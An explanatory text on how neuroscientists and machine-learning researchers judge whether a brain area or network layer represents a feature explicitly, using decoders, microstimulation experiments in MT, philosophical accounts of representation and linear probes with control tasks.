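A neuron that fires at 12 spikes per second for naturalistic textures and 8 for noise has an index of 0.2, which is the difference between the two rates divided by their sum. Most V2 cells responded more to the naturalistic textures, while the responses of V1 cells differed much less. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* reports that the preference was present from the start of the V2 response but only in the later part of the V1 response, so V1 may receive it from V2 through feedback.

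More recent recordings show the preference for naturalistic texture over noise growing from area to area. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* measures this preference with d′, the difference between the average responses to texture and noise divided by the trial-to-trial spread. The mean d′ was −0.07 in V1 (a slight preference for noise), 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4. There is no obvious point at which texture goes from implicit to explicit.

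The ranking also depends on the feature. *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* tested linear decoders on a two-stage model and on recordings from macaques. Texture family was easier to decode from the second stage, corresponding to V2, than from the first, corresponding to V1, but individual images from the same family were easier to tell apart at the first stage. V2 thus seems to represent texture family more explicitly than V1 does, and individual images less explicitly, which is another case of Marr's trade-off.

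V2 may be less distinct from V1 than the single-cell results suggest. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* simulated V2 cells as weighted sums of V1 inputs, and the model cells preferred naturalistic textures more than V1 cells did. If real V2 cells get their preference this way, a linear readout of V1 could reproduce it. As with pattern cells in MT, weak selectivity in single V1 cells does not rule out a linear readout from the V1 population. The macaque decoding results are better evidence that V2 is distinct because they compare populations.

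### Untangling object manifolds

DiCarlo and Cox's crumpled surfaces give a geometric picture of what increases along the pathway. An object manifold is the set of all a population's responses to one object across its possible positions, sizes, poses and so on. *Untangling* means transforming the manifolds until a hyperplane can separate them. Chung and Abbott (2021) point out in *Neural population geometry* that real data usually form clouds of points rather than smooth surfaces, because neurons are noisy and experimenters can show only some of the possible images.

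One can measure how untangled the manifolds are by asking how many of them fit into the population's response space. Imagine sorting P objects into two groups at random and looking for a hyperplane that separates the groups. The manifold capacity is the largest number of objects per neuron for which this usually works:

α = P / N

If each object produced a single point, with no variation, the capacity would be 2, so 100 neurons could handle about 200 objects. Manifolds take up more room than points, which lowers the capacity. Chung and Abbott explain that capacity depends on the manifolds' radius (their size relative to the distance between them) and their dimension (the number of directions in which they extend). Small manifolds with many dimensions can have about the same capacity as larger ones with few. Two areas may therefore represent object identity equally explicitly by this measure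 even though their manifolds have different shapes.

### Factorisation and invariance

An area can make identity easy to read by discarding everything else, which is called invariance. A complex cell, for example, discards phase. An area can also keep the other features but let them vary in directions that do not interfere with identity, which is called factorisation. Chung and Abbott describe untangling in the second way, as separating objects while keeping information about their pose, position and scale.

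Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Let a be +1 for a car and −1 for a chair, and let p be +1 for an object on the right and −1 for one on the left. A negative response means a firing rate below the neuron's average.

| Code | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Linear readout of object | Linear readout of position | Readout of object learned on the right also works on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
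| Invariant | a | a | yes | no | yes |
| Factorised | a + p | a − p | yes, from the sum | yes, from the difference | yes |
| Overlapping | a + p | p | yes, from the difference | yes | no |
| Tangled | a × p | p | no | yes | no |

In the factorised code, each neuron responds to both the object and its position, so neither neuron is invariant to either feature. But changing the object moves the population response along one diagonal, and changing its position moves it along the other, at right angles to the first. The population therefore represents the two features separately.

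The overlapping code also passes the linear test for both features, but a readout trained with objects at one position can fail at the other. When the object is on the right, neuron 1 responds with 2 to a car and 0 to a chair, while neuron 2 stays at 1. A readout trained there would naturally use neuron 1 with a threshold of 1. On the left, neuron 1 responds with 0 to a car and −2 to a chair, so the readout would classify both as chairs.

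Factorisation also comes in degrees. One way to measure it is to take the variation in responses caused by one feature and calculate the share that lies outside the directions in which the other features cause variation. For position, this share is 1 in the factorised code and one half in the overlapping code. In monkey recordings, both factorisation and invariance increase from V4 to IT. Rotating the recorded responses so that identity overlaps more with the other features makes objects much harder to decode, even though average firing rates and invariance stay the same.

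### Four ways to measure degree

The most common measure is accuracy with a fixed number of neurons. Another is the number of neurons needed for a fixed accuracy. If N neurons each have the same d′ and their noise is independent, the best linear readout of two equally likely alternatives is right with probability

accuracy = Φ(d′√N / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As an illustration, we can apply this to the texture results, pretending that every site has its area's average selectivity:

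| Area | Mean d′ | Accuracy with 1 site | Accuracy with 100 sites | Sites needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | −0.07 | 51% | 64% | about 2,200 |
| V2 | 0.15 | 53% | 77% | about 480 |
| V4 | 0.50 | 60% | 99% | about 43 |

With a single site, the areas are almost equally accurate. With 100 sites their accuracies differ greatly, and with several thousand they would all be close to perfect. The main difference between V2 and V4 is that V2 needs about eleven times as many sites to reach the same accuracy. Real populations would give different numbers, because selectivity varies from site to site and neurons share some of their noise.

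Experimenters can also measure explicitness by how many training examples a decoder needs, instead of how many neurons. Hong's team plotted accuracy against the number of images used to fit each decoder. This measure distinguishes codes that are equally readable once the weights are known, such as the factorised and overlapping codes.

A third approach is to look for the simplest class of decoder that succeeds. By this measure, complex cells signal orientation across phases more explicitly than simple cells do, because a single complex cell is enough. But not all classes can be ranked by simplicity. For example, a radial basis function and a weighted sum each succeed on some problems where the other fails.

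The fourth measure is usable information. Pohl and colleagues describe how to estimate it from a decoder that assigns a probability to each possible value of the feature. On each trial, the decoder's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so the loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as it falls. The estimated information, in bits, is how far the decoder's average loss falls below the average loss from using only how common each value is. If the decoder fits badly, the result underestimates the true information.

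Machine-learning researchers turn this shortfall into a measure in its own right, called *V-information*, where V is the permitted family of decoders. Using D for the family, as before, the usable information is

I_D(r → F) = H(F) − min over g in D of E[−log₂ g(F | r)]

Here H(F) is the uncertainty about the feature before seeing the responses r, and g(F | r) is the probability that decoder g gives to the feature's true value. The quantity equals mutual information if D contains every possible decoder. If D is limited, the data processing inequality no longer applies, so processing the responses can increase the quantity.

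In the exclusive-or example, the two upstream units carry 1 bit of information about the edge. Suppose D contains logistic decoders, which turn a weighted sum into a probability along a smooth S-shaped curve. The best of them assigns a probability of 50% every time, so the usable information is 0 bits. Once the area adds the product unit, the usable information approaches 1 bit as the decoder's weights grow. Accuracy rose from 75% to 100% in the same case, so the upstream area was partly explicit when measured by accuracy but not when measured by usable information. Even a small change to the decoder can matter, since one that applies a hard threshold and then assigns one probability to each side gives the upstream area about 0.31 bits.

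*Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* used a related measure. It tested whether a linear decoder could tell two objects apart across 23 views of each, using one neuron's responses, and scored the decoder by the mutual information between the true and predicted labels. It notes that neurons can carry similar amounts of information about an object across views but differ in how much of it a linear decoder can extract. Linear separability increased from V1 to a visual area further to the side of the rat's brain.

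### How a ranking of areas can reverse

Degrees are useful for comparing areas only if the comparison is fair. Imagine that neurons in area A have a d′ of 0.3 for some feature and neurons in area B have a d′ of 0.2, again with independent noise. The feature is easier to read from A, but an experiment could easily suggest the opposite:

| Experiment | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons from each area | 93% | 84% |
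| 50 neurons from A and 200 from B | 86% | 92% |
| 100 from each, but twice as much noise in A's recordings | 77% | 84% |
| 100 from each, four times the d′, and A's signal lost on 1% of trials | 99.5% | 100% |

The last row shows a ceiling effect. The task is so easy that both areas would score almost 100%, so a few bad trials determine which area ranks higher. A harder task would make the difference visible again. Sampling also affects real results. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* reports a larger gap between V2 and V4 than an earlier analysis did, although both used sessions from the same series of recordings.

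Experimenters can match the number of neurons and choose moderately difficult tasks, but matching noise is harder because some of it comes from the brain and some from the electrodes. They can also test specific alternative explanations. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* compared inferior temporal cortex (IT) and V4 on 29 tests involving letters and words. V4 neurons have smaller receptive fields, which might have given them an advantage with small letters, but IT did better at all three letter sizes, from 0.8 to 1.6 degrees.

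Which area is more explicit can depend on how many neurons are read. Suppose that neurons in A share noise that no readout can remove, which keeps accuracy below 84% however many neurons the readout uses. With 25 neurons, accuracy would still be higher in A than in B (about 73% versus 69%), but with 400 it would be higher in B (about 98% versus 83%). The feature would therefore be easier to read from A for a downstream neuron with few inputs, and from B for one with many. A claim that one area is more explicit than another needs to specify the number of neurons as well as the feature.

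### Is a weighted sum the right standard?

All of these comparisons except the search for the simplest decoder class require choosing a class in advance, usually linear decoders. That choice is too strict if downstream neurons use their own nonlinearities. Someone who treats explicitness as all-or-none would then wrongly call some features implicit. Treating it as a matter of degree makes the error smaller but still gives the area too low a score.

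The linear standard can also be too easy to meet. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* reports recordings from the human lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects, using images in which shape and category varied separately. The neurons mostly coded shape, but linear decoders could still classify category reliably, even in data sets that were entirely shape-based. With enough neurons, some weighted sum of shape signals often happens to separate the categories in the test. It is debatable whether this counts as an explicit representation of category, but high linear accuracy does not require neurons tuned to category.

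Baker and colleagues note that rotating a population's responses doesn't affect an unrestricted linear decoder but may affect what a neuron with few inputs can decode. Suppose an area has 10,000 neurons and a downstream neuron receives input from 100 of them. If every neuron in the area has a d′ of 0.1, a readout of the whole area is almost perfect, but the downstream neuron can reach only 69% accuracy. If a single neuron carries the whole signal, a readout of the whole area is perfect, but the downstream neuron has only a 1% chance of being connected to that neuron, unless development or learning guides the wiring.

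For IT, this worry seems less serious. According to the study of letters and words, sparse readouts from a limited number of IT neurons are enough to support many visual discrimination tasks. An experimenter can limit how many neurons the decoder uses, though nobody knows exactly what the limit should be for a given connection in the brain.

Pohl and colleagues object to fixing any limit on a code's complexity in advance. They expect the brain to use linear codes for some features, especially ones that matter for survival. But the brain is a deep network and can approximate codes of any complexity, so they argue that the limits "have to be discovered empirically". One way to do this is to test how well different decoders predict an animal's errors. If an edge is tilted by 30 degrees and the animal reports 25, a correct model of the code should often give 25 on that trial too, unless the error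 arose later. If a nonlinear decoder predicts such errors better than a linear one, that is evidence that the brain reads the area nonlinearly. Hong's finding that weighted sums of IT responses predict human performance is evidence of this kind for a linear readout, although the neurons were in monkeys and the judgements came from people.

One argument for testing every area with the same decoder is that it makes the areas comparable. If researchers test each area with the decoder that best models its own downstream circuit, a higher score may reflect a better decoder rather than a code that is easier to read. A linear decoder can serve as the common standard even if no neuron computes exactly the weighted sum that the decoder uses.

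Each position seems right about a different question. Researchers have to discover the decoder to find out how a particular circuit reads an area. To find out where along a pathway a feature becomes easier to read, they need to hold the decoder fixed, and ideally repeat the comparison with several classes of decoder and several numbers of neurons. If IT outperforms V4 with sparse, linear and mildly nonlinear readouts, they can rank the two areas without knowing which of these readouts the brain uses.

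## Is a feature that passes the test really represented?

The most common objection to treating readable features as represented is that a feature can pass both parts of the test even if the rest of the brain never reads it from that area. Other critics doubt that distinctness should be required, and several recent accounts of representation use entirely different criteria.

### The decoder's dictum

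*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) argues against what it calls the "decoder's dictum", the claim that if someone can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. Supporters reason that a linear classifier works roughly as a downstream neuron does, so the brain should be able to use whatever the classifier extracts. They usually reject nonlinear decoders as too powerful. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders also pick up too much, because they use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

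For example, a classifier can decode the orientation of a grating from fMRI activity in human V1. V1 neurons that prefer similar orientations sit together in columns, on a scale of about 2 millimetres. A typical voxel is more than 2 millimetres on each side, so it should blur the columns. Researchers disagree about why decoding works anyway. Voxels may happen to contain slightly more of some columns than others, preferred orientations may vary across V1's map of the visual field, or the classifier may pick up activity caused by the outer edges of the gratings.

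In one fMRI experiment, a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from the human counterpart of MT, although a much larger share of neurons is direction-selective in MT. Later work found that V1, V2 and V3 respond more strongly to some directions than to others. MT lacks this bias, which may explain the difference in accuracy. A ranking of the two areas by these scores would probably reflect a quirk of the measurement.

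fMRI can also miss a feature that neurons signal clearly. In the face-selective regions of the macaque brain, another experiment could decode the angle of a face from fMRI. It could not decode the identity of the face from the regions furthest forward, even though recordings from single neurons there show strong selectivity for identity.

These examples are good reasons to distrust comparisons based on fMRI, but they are a weaker objection to the definition. Extractability concerns the signals that neurons send to other neurons, while fMRI measures blood oxygen levels, which no neuron receives as input. The examples show that accuracy measured from voxels can be a poor estimate of the accuracy a downstream neuron could achieve.

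Even when the data come from neurons, a linear decoder can still use information that the brain doesn't use. For example, deCharms and Zador describe an MT neuron that fires just like a normal one but has no axon. A decoder would do equally well with either neuron, although silencing the one without an axon would have no effect on the rest of the brain.

One remedy is to check whether the decoded information predicts behaviour. In an fMRI study of shape discrimination, both early visual areas and the lateral occipital complex carried information about an object's category. In the lateral occipital complex, the category could be decoded only when people answered correctly. Early visual areas showed no such difference, which suggests that people's answers depended on the lateral occipital complex.

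Ritchie and colleagues don't think this is enough, because activity can correlate with the information that guides behaviour without being the source of it. They prefer to test whether the structure of the activity predicts behaviour in a way that fits a psychological model. For example, people categorise an object faster when the activity it evokes lies further from a linear classifier's boundary, much as they respond faster when the evidence is clearer. This relationship is better evidence than accuracy alone, but it is still a correlation.

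### What happens when experimenters change activity in MT

An experimenter can test whether the brain uses a signal by removing it or changing it. The classic experiments did both in MT, using a display of moving dots. Some of the dots move together in one direction, while the rest reappear at random places. The percentage of dots that move together is called the coherence, and the lower it is, the harder it is to judge the direction.

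In 1988, Newsome and Paré injected area MT of trained monkeys with a toxin that kills neurons. Afterwards the monkeys needed much higher coherence to judge the direction of the dots. The contrast they needed to judge the orientation of a stationary grating hardly changed, so the lesions had not simply made them worse at seeing or at performing tasks.

A lesion shows that a task depends on an area, but it reveals little about how the rest of the brain interprets the area's activity. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, tested this by adding activity. As the review *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes, the monkeys judged the overall direction of the dots and reported it by moving their eyes to one of two targets. The experimenters found a cluster of MT neurons that shared a preferred direction,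 placed the dots in the cluster's receptive field, and had the monkeys choose between that direction and its opposite. On half of the trials, they stimulated the cluster with a weak current through an electrode.

The current made the monkeys choose the cluster's preferred direction more often. In 1992, the group published a larger series of 139 experiments. Stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' choices in 89 of them, and in 86 of those 89 the change was towards the preferred direction.

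One way to express the size of such an effect is to ask how much extra coherence would have changed the choices by the same amount. Suppose that the probability of choosing the preferred direction is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−0.1 · (c + m)])

Here c is the coherence in percent, with a minus sign for dots moving in the opposite direction, and m is the effect of the current. If the current is worth 10% coherence, the choices come out like this:

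| Motion of the dots | Choices of preferred direction, no current | With current |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in the opposite direction | 5% | 12% |
| 10% in the opposite direction | 27% | 50% |
| No coherent motion | 50% | 73% |
| 10% in the preferred direction | 73% | 88% |
| 30% in the preferred direction | 95% | 98% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the direction of the effect matters. The current raises all the percentages, as if the monkeys had seen more dots moving in the preferred direction. If it merely disrupted MT, it should push them all towards 50%, making the monkeys worse at judging both directions.

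Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) combined these results with evidence that MT neurons are sensitive enough to the dots to account for the monkeys' performance. They concluded that judgements of direction in their experiments "rely heavily" on direction-selective neurons in MT.

Stimulation can also reveal readable signals that an animal doesn't use. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys. Many MT neurons are tuned both to direction and to disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. In two of the monkeys, stimulating sites with little selectivity for disparity strongly biased judgements of direction, while stimulating sites with strong selectivity for it had little or no effect. A decoder could have read direction from both kinds of site, but these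 monkeys seem to have relied mostly on the sites with little selectivity for disparity, perhaps because of the strategy they had learned for the task.

### Can an area represent a feature that it only copies?

The stimulation results give us a reason to doubt that representation requires distinctness. MT seems to inherit its basic direction selectivity from V1, so it probably fails the distinctness test for the direction of simple motion. Yet stimulating MT neurons changes which direction a monkey reports. If distinctness were necessary, we might have to say that MT doesn't represent the direction of motion, even though the monkey uses MT to judge it.

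MT's large receptive fields average out the randomly placed dots, but a readout with enough inputs from V1 could do this too. So the averaging counts as something MT adds in this task only if a readout from MT performs better than such a readout from V1.

Copying a signal can also be useful in itself. Baker and colleagues point out that one brain area can't use information in another if no signal can reach it in time. Suppose the circuit that controls eye movements receives input from MT but not from V1. An exact copy of V1's direction signals in MT would then let the animal look where the dots are going, even though the signals' format hadn't changed.

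It is best to treat the two conditions as tests of different things, namely whether a feature is easy to read from an area and whether that area made it easier to read. We can then say that direction is explicit in both V1 and MT but became explicit in V1.

We lose little by dropping distinctness as a requirement for representation. The original worry was that the retina would count as representing faces, and extractability alone rules that out. We still need distinctness to identify which area computed the feature.

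### When an area has no clear set of inputs

Judging distinctness also requires knowing which signals an area receives. *Visual Pathways Serving Motion Detection in the Mammalian Brain* lists both V1 and V2 among MT's major inputs, and other signals reach MT without passing through V1. An abstract in *The 13th Annual Asia Pacific Conference on Vision, 2017* reports that damage to V1 reduced the number of direction-selective MT cells, but that many of the other cells were still tuned to speed and changed their firing with the coherence of moving dots.

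Leaving out an input biases the test toward finding MT distinct, because an extra input can only raise the accuracy that MT has to exceed. A finding that an area is distinct is therefore always more provisional than a finding that it adds nothing. Another input could overturn a finding that the feature is easier to read from MT than from V1, but it couldn't make MT distinct if the feature is already as easy to read from V1 alone.

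Feedback causes a more serious problem. Suppose areas A and B send signals to each other, and a feature is equally easy to read from both. Each area is then an input to the other, so neither is distinct. If the feature isn't easy to read from any other area, no area passes the formal test, even though one of the two must have helped make the feature easy to read.

The solution is to take time into account. We can compare an area's activity at time t with the activity of its inputs a little earlier:

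E_D(F, A at time t) > E_D(F, U at time t − δ)

where δ is the time that signals need to travel between them. V1's late preference for naturalistic textures, for example, shouldn't count against V2, which shows the preference from the start.

This works less well for features that take several steps to compute within one area, as pattern motion in MT seems to. The area's own earlier activity is then one of its inputs. If we include it in U, the area is distinct only while accuracy is still rising. If we leave it out, we measure what the area adds over the whole response. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can give different answers.

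### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and function

Pohl and colleagues don't try to define representation. They describe four kinds of evidence that neuroscientists offer for it. Writing s for the feature and r for the neural response, the first two are

- Sensitivity: I(s; r) / H(s)
- Specificity: I(s; r) / H(r)

A response is highly sensitive to a feature if it reveals the feature, and highly specific to it if the feature explains most of the variation in the response. A neuron that always fires for faces but also fires for many other things could be sensitive to faces without being very specific to them. The third kind of evidence is invariance, as when complex cells respond to a grating regardless of its phase. The fourth is functionality, which means other parts of the brain use the response to get information about the feature.

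The exclusive-or example shows how these measures relate to extractability. The feature is again whether exactly one of two spots is bright:

| Activity in the area | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance to the left spot | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left spot, right spot | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 75% |
| Left spot, right spot, their product | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Edge only (with a little noise) | about 1 | about 1 | 1 | about 100% |

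The first two areas have the same scores for sensitivity, specificity and invariance, because the product adds no information. Only the linear readout distinguishes them. So an area can make a feature explicit without becoming more specific to it, and the information-theoretic measures can miss the change.

Pohl and colleagues do allow for format when they interpret decoders. A researcher can use a decoder just to estimate how much information a response carries, and a flexible decoder is often better for this. A researcher can also use a decoder to model how the brain reads the response, and then it makes sense to restrict the decoder. Extractability belongs to the second use, so it is best understood as a hypothesis about functionality that still needs testing.

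Their framework also exposes a gap in the definition. Suppose that we want to know whether a neuron represents the ripeness of apples, and we test it with a variety that is red when ripe and green when unripe. A neuron that responds only to red will let us decode ripeness perfectly. If we switch to a variety whose ripe apples may be either colour, the neuron may tell us nothing. The remedy is to measure sensitivity with the other feature, n, held fixed:

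I(s; r | n) / H(s | n)

For the neuron that responds only to red, this quantity is zero when n is colour and ripeness still varies within each colour. Extractability has no built-in safeguard like this, because its accuracy score depends on the stimuli the experimenter chooses. A feature may pass the test on one set of images only because it varies with another feature that the neurons respond to.

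Functionality is the hardest of the four to establish. The activity of single V1 neurons partly predicts which orientation a monkey reports, even when the stimulus has no orientation. This suggests that random fluctuations in V1 influence what the monkey sees, but another area could cause both the fluctuations and the reports. Interventions are more convincing, and they can reveal different uses for similar information. Stimulating MT changes which direction a monkey perceives, while stimulating the lateral intraparietal area, a region involved in decisions, changes how quickly the monkey reports a particular direction. Pohl and colleagues take this as a sign that the second area represents the strength of the evidence for a direction.

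### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort existing ideas about representation into three levels:

- At Level 1, an internal state represents anything it carries information about.
- At Level 2, the information must also be usable, because it is relevant to the system's goals, has a format that the system could read, or both.
- At Level 3, the system must actually use the state.

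Extractability is a Level 2 idea, but it covers only format. A rat's brain might contain an easily readable signal about the texture of a maze's walls. If the rat is looking for food and the texture makes no difference to its route, the signal isn't useful for that task, though it could become useful if the rat wanted to climb out. The two-part definition counts texture as explicit in both cases, which seems right as a description of what the brain has made available but wrong as a description of what the rat needs to know.

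Distinctness also fits best at Level 2, because it concerns format, and at Level 1 no area could improve on its inputs.

Baker and colleagues offer a good counterexample to the view that Level 3 is the proper standard and the other levels are approximations to it. Someone might memorise a phrase in a foreign language without knowing what it means. The stored phrase may have no effect on how they respond to speakers of the language, but it can help them later as they learn. A strict requirement of current use would exclude the phrase.

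Evidence that the brain uses a state can also leave the state's format and content unsettled. Researchers have known for decades that neurons in the frog's optic tectum, a visual structure in the midbrain, respond to small moving dark spots and help the frog catch prey. They still debate whether the neurons represent food or just small moving objects. So Level 3 isn't just Level 2 with an extra condition, because a researcher can show that the brain uses a state without knowing what the state represents or in what format.

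### Misrepresentation

Most philosophers think a representation must be able to be wrong, as a map is when it shows a bridge where there isn't one. Error isn't possible at Level 1, just as smoke can't misrepresent fire. If a region responds to both faces and electrical outlets that look like faces, its response carries the information that one or the other is present. To call its response to an outlet a mistake, we have to assume that its job is to detect faces.

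*Readout Representation* instead says that a state misrepresents a stimulus if the readout recovers the wrong value from that state. The readout must also get at least two different values right for other stimuli, so that a system that always gives the same answer doesn't count as misrepresenting every stimulus it gets wrong. For example, if the readout is a person's report, and they see a rope but report a snake, their brain state misrepresents the rope as a snake.

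The account is broad because the cause of a state doesn't matter, so many states can represent the same thing. The researchers showed this by adding noise to the activity of artificial neural networks and searching for the input that best reproduced the altered activity. In the lower layers of VGG19, an image-recognition network, they could still recover the original image closely when the correlation between the original and altered activity had fallen to about 0.3. However, the search uses the whole network up to the layer in question, which is far more computation than a weighted sum, so recovering information this way doesn't show that the layer represents it explicitly.

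The formal version of extractability has a different problem with error, because using the best readout in the class D can hide a systematic mistake. Suppose someone puts on glasses that swap left and right, and for a while reaches to the wrong side of every object. A linear readout fitted before they put on the glasses now gives the wrong side every time, so its accuracy is 0%. A new readout fitted to data recorded with the glasses on reverses the weights and scores 100%. By the formal test, the object's location is as explicit as before, even though the person still reaches to the wrong side.

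To call these states misrepresentations, we need to specify a readout, and the natural choice is the one the brain uses. Two readouts can have the same average accuracy but give different answers on a particular trial. We can't tell from accuracy alone which one the animal relies on, so we can't say whether the brain misrepresented the stimulus on that trial. We can therefore use extractability to measure how often a readout could be right, but to explain a particular error we need evidence about the readout the brain uses.

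### How researchers use the word

If neuroscientists agreed on what "representation" means, their usage might help decide between these accounts. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to test whether they agree. The survey was completed by 736 people, and the analysis covered the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers who remained after exclusions. Participants read four short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to faces or other objects. They then rated on a 7-point scale whether they would say that the activity represented the stimulus, carried information about it, was about it, responded to it, processed it or identified it.

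The great majority in each discipline said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether particular activity represented a stimulus, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. They were more willing to say that the brain responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it.

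The survey also varied some of the conditions that theories of representation disagree about:

- It made little difference whether the activity came from one neuron or a whole area.
- Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if the area responded only to faces than if it also responded to houses. For neuroscientists, the effect was small and not statistically significant.
- Telling participants that the area was part of a larger face-recognition network had no detectable effect on their use of "represents".
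- When an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists tended not to call this a misrepresentation.

The third result suggests that many researchers don't treat use as a requirement, at least when judging a brief description, but the descriptions may have been too brief for a confident answer. A neuroscientist who reads that an area responds to faces might reasonably want to know whether it responds to faces in different positions, or what happens if someone stimulates it, before saying what it represents.

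Favela and Machery think such an imprecise concept could lead to fruitless debates, and they raise the possibility of reforming it or giving it up. In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) argues that this is premature. He thinks a concept can have a legitimate role in science without neatly sorting brain activity into representations and everything else.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa go further in *'Neuronal representation' is not a defective concept*, arguing that the ambiguity is unavoidable for now. Neuroscientists use the concept to explain how the brain makes perception, memory and decisions possible, but they don't yet know what form a successful explanation will take. It might involve single neurons, networks or patterns that unfold over time, so adopting a strict definition now could rule out the correct explanation.

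Their example from the retina is also a problem for the two-part definition. If you press on your closed eye, you may see spots of light, because retinal neurons respond to pressure as well as to light. Suppose the pressure produces a pattern of activity that a weighted sum could easily distinguish from the patterns caused by images. Pressure would then pass both parts of the test, because it would be easy to extract from the retina and no easier to extract from any earlier visual area. Yet scientists say the retina represents light, not pressure, because only its responses to light help explain how we see.

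## How is the same test run on an artificial neural network?

The test needs few changes. An artificial neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers made of simple units. In the simplest networks, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as setting negative values to zero. We replace the brain area with a layer and firing rates with the units' outputs, called activations. The readout becomes a *probe*, a decoder that the experimenter trains to predict a feature from the activations.

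Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear probes to the layers of image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading without affecting the network's weights. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace the method back to decoding studies in neuroscience. Probing has the same problem as decoding from the retina, because a flexible enough probe can find in the raw input anything that a later layer contains.

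### The procedure

Suppose we want to know where a network trained on photographs makes it easy to tell chairs from cars. We first need pictures in which only the objects themselves distinguish the two categories. If all the cars are on roads, a probe can succeed by detecting asphalt, just as a neuron that responds to red can seem to signal ripeness. Chairs and cars should therefore appear on the same backgrounds and in the same range of positions and sizes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that researchers often have to use whatever annotated datasets exist, and that few studies have examined how the choice of dataset affects the result.

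Next we fix the decoder class before seeing any results. Alain and Bengio used linear probes partly because the last step of such a network is a linear classifier. The choice is less obvious for networks whose layers do more than one weighted sum each. Ivanova and colleagues point out that most layer-to-layer transformations in language models are nonlinear, so a linear probe may not match what the next layer can compute.

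We then train a separate probe on each layer and another on the raw input, using the same pictures. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(W h + b)

where h is the list of activations, and W and b are the numbers to be fitted. Each possible value of the feature gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training cannot get stuck on a poor solution, because this fitting problem has no local minima. Size can be a difficulty, though. Some early layers of the image network Inception v3 have a few million activations per picture, so Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a random subset of them. For another network they averaged each type of activation over the whole image.

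Finally, we test the probes on pictures that were not used to train them, with different chairs and cars in new positions and on new backgrounds. Related examples must all go in either the training data or the test data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed language models while the models wrote out their reasoning. Activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so a random split would have put near-duplicates in both the training and the test data. They therefore split the data by question, so that no probe was tested on a chain used to train it.

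### Which comparison tests which condition

Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8%. To judge whether the feature is extractable, we compare that score with the threshold τ, which depends on the task. Human performance can help us choose τ, as can the accuracy of a separate network trained only to predict the feature.

To test distinctness, we compare a probe on the layer with probes on the previous layer and on the raw input. If a probe on layer 5 does no better than a probe on layer 4, layer 5 has not made the feature easier to read. If it does no better than a probe on the raw input, the feature is no easier to read at layer 5 than it was in the input.

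A probe's result can also be compared with its result on a copy of the network that has random weights. Neuroscientists can't make this comparison, because they can't randomise all the synapses in a monkey's visual system and record again. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. The largest improvement came from the first step that set negative values to zero, the same operation that made orientation easy to read from the model simple cells.

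Random layers can do this because a weighted sum followed by rectification is a nonlinear function of the input, even when the weights are untrained. With enough such functions, some are likely to be useful, as the product unit was in the exclusive-or example. An untrained layer can therefore pass the formal test for distinctness. By comparing a trained layer with a random one, we can measure how much of its advantage over the input comes from training and how much from the network's architecture.

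### When the probe learns the task itself

A high score can also reflect what the probe has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe might do well by recognising each word and remembering its usual part of speech. The activations would then need to identify the word, but not be organised by part of speech.

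To measure this, Hewitt and Liang built a *control task*. They gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. The only way to predict these tags is to memorise them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real tags but far better at memorising the random ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is the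 usual way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe there can rely more on memorized tags.

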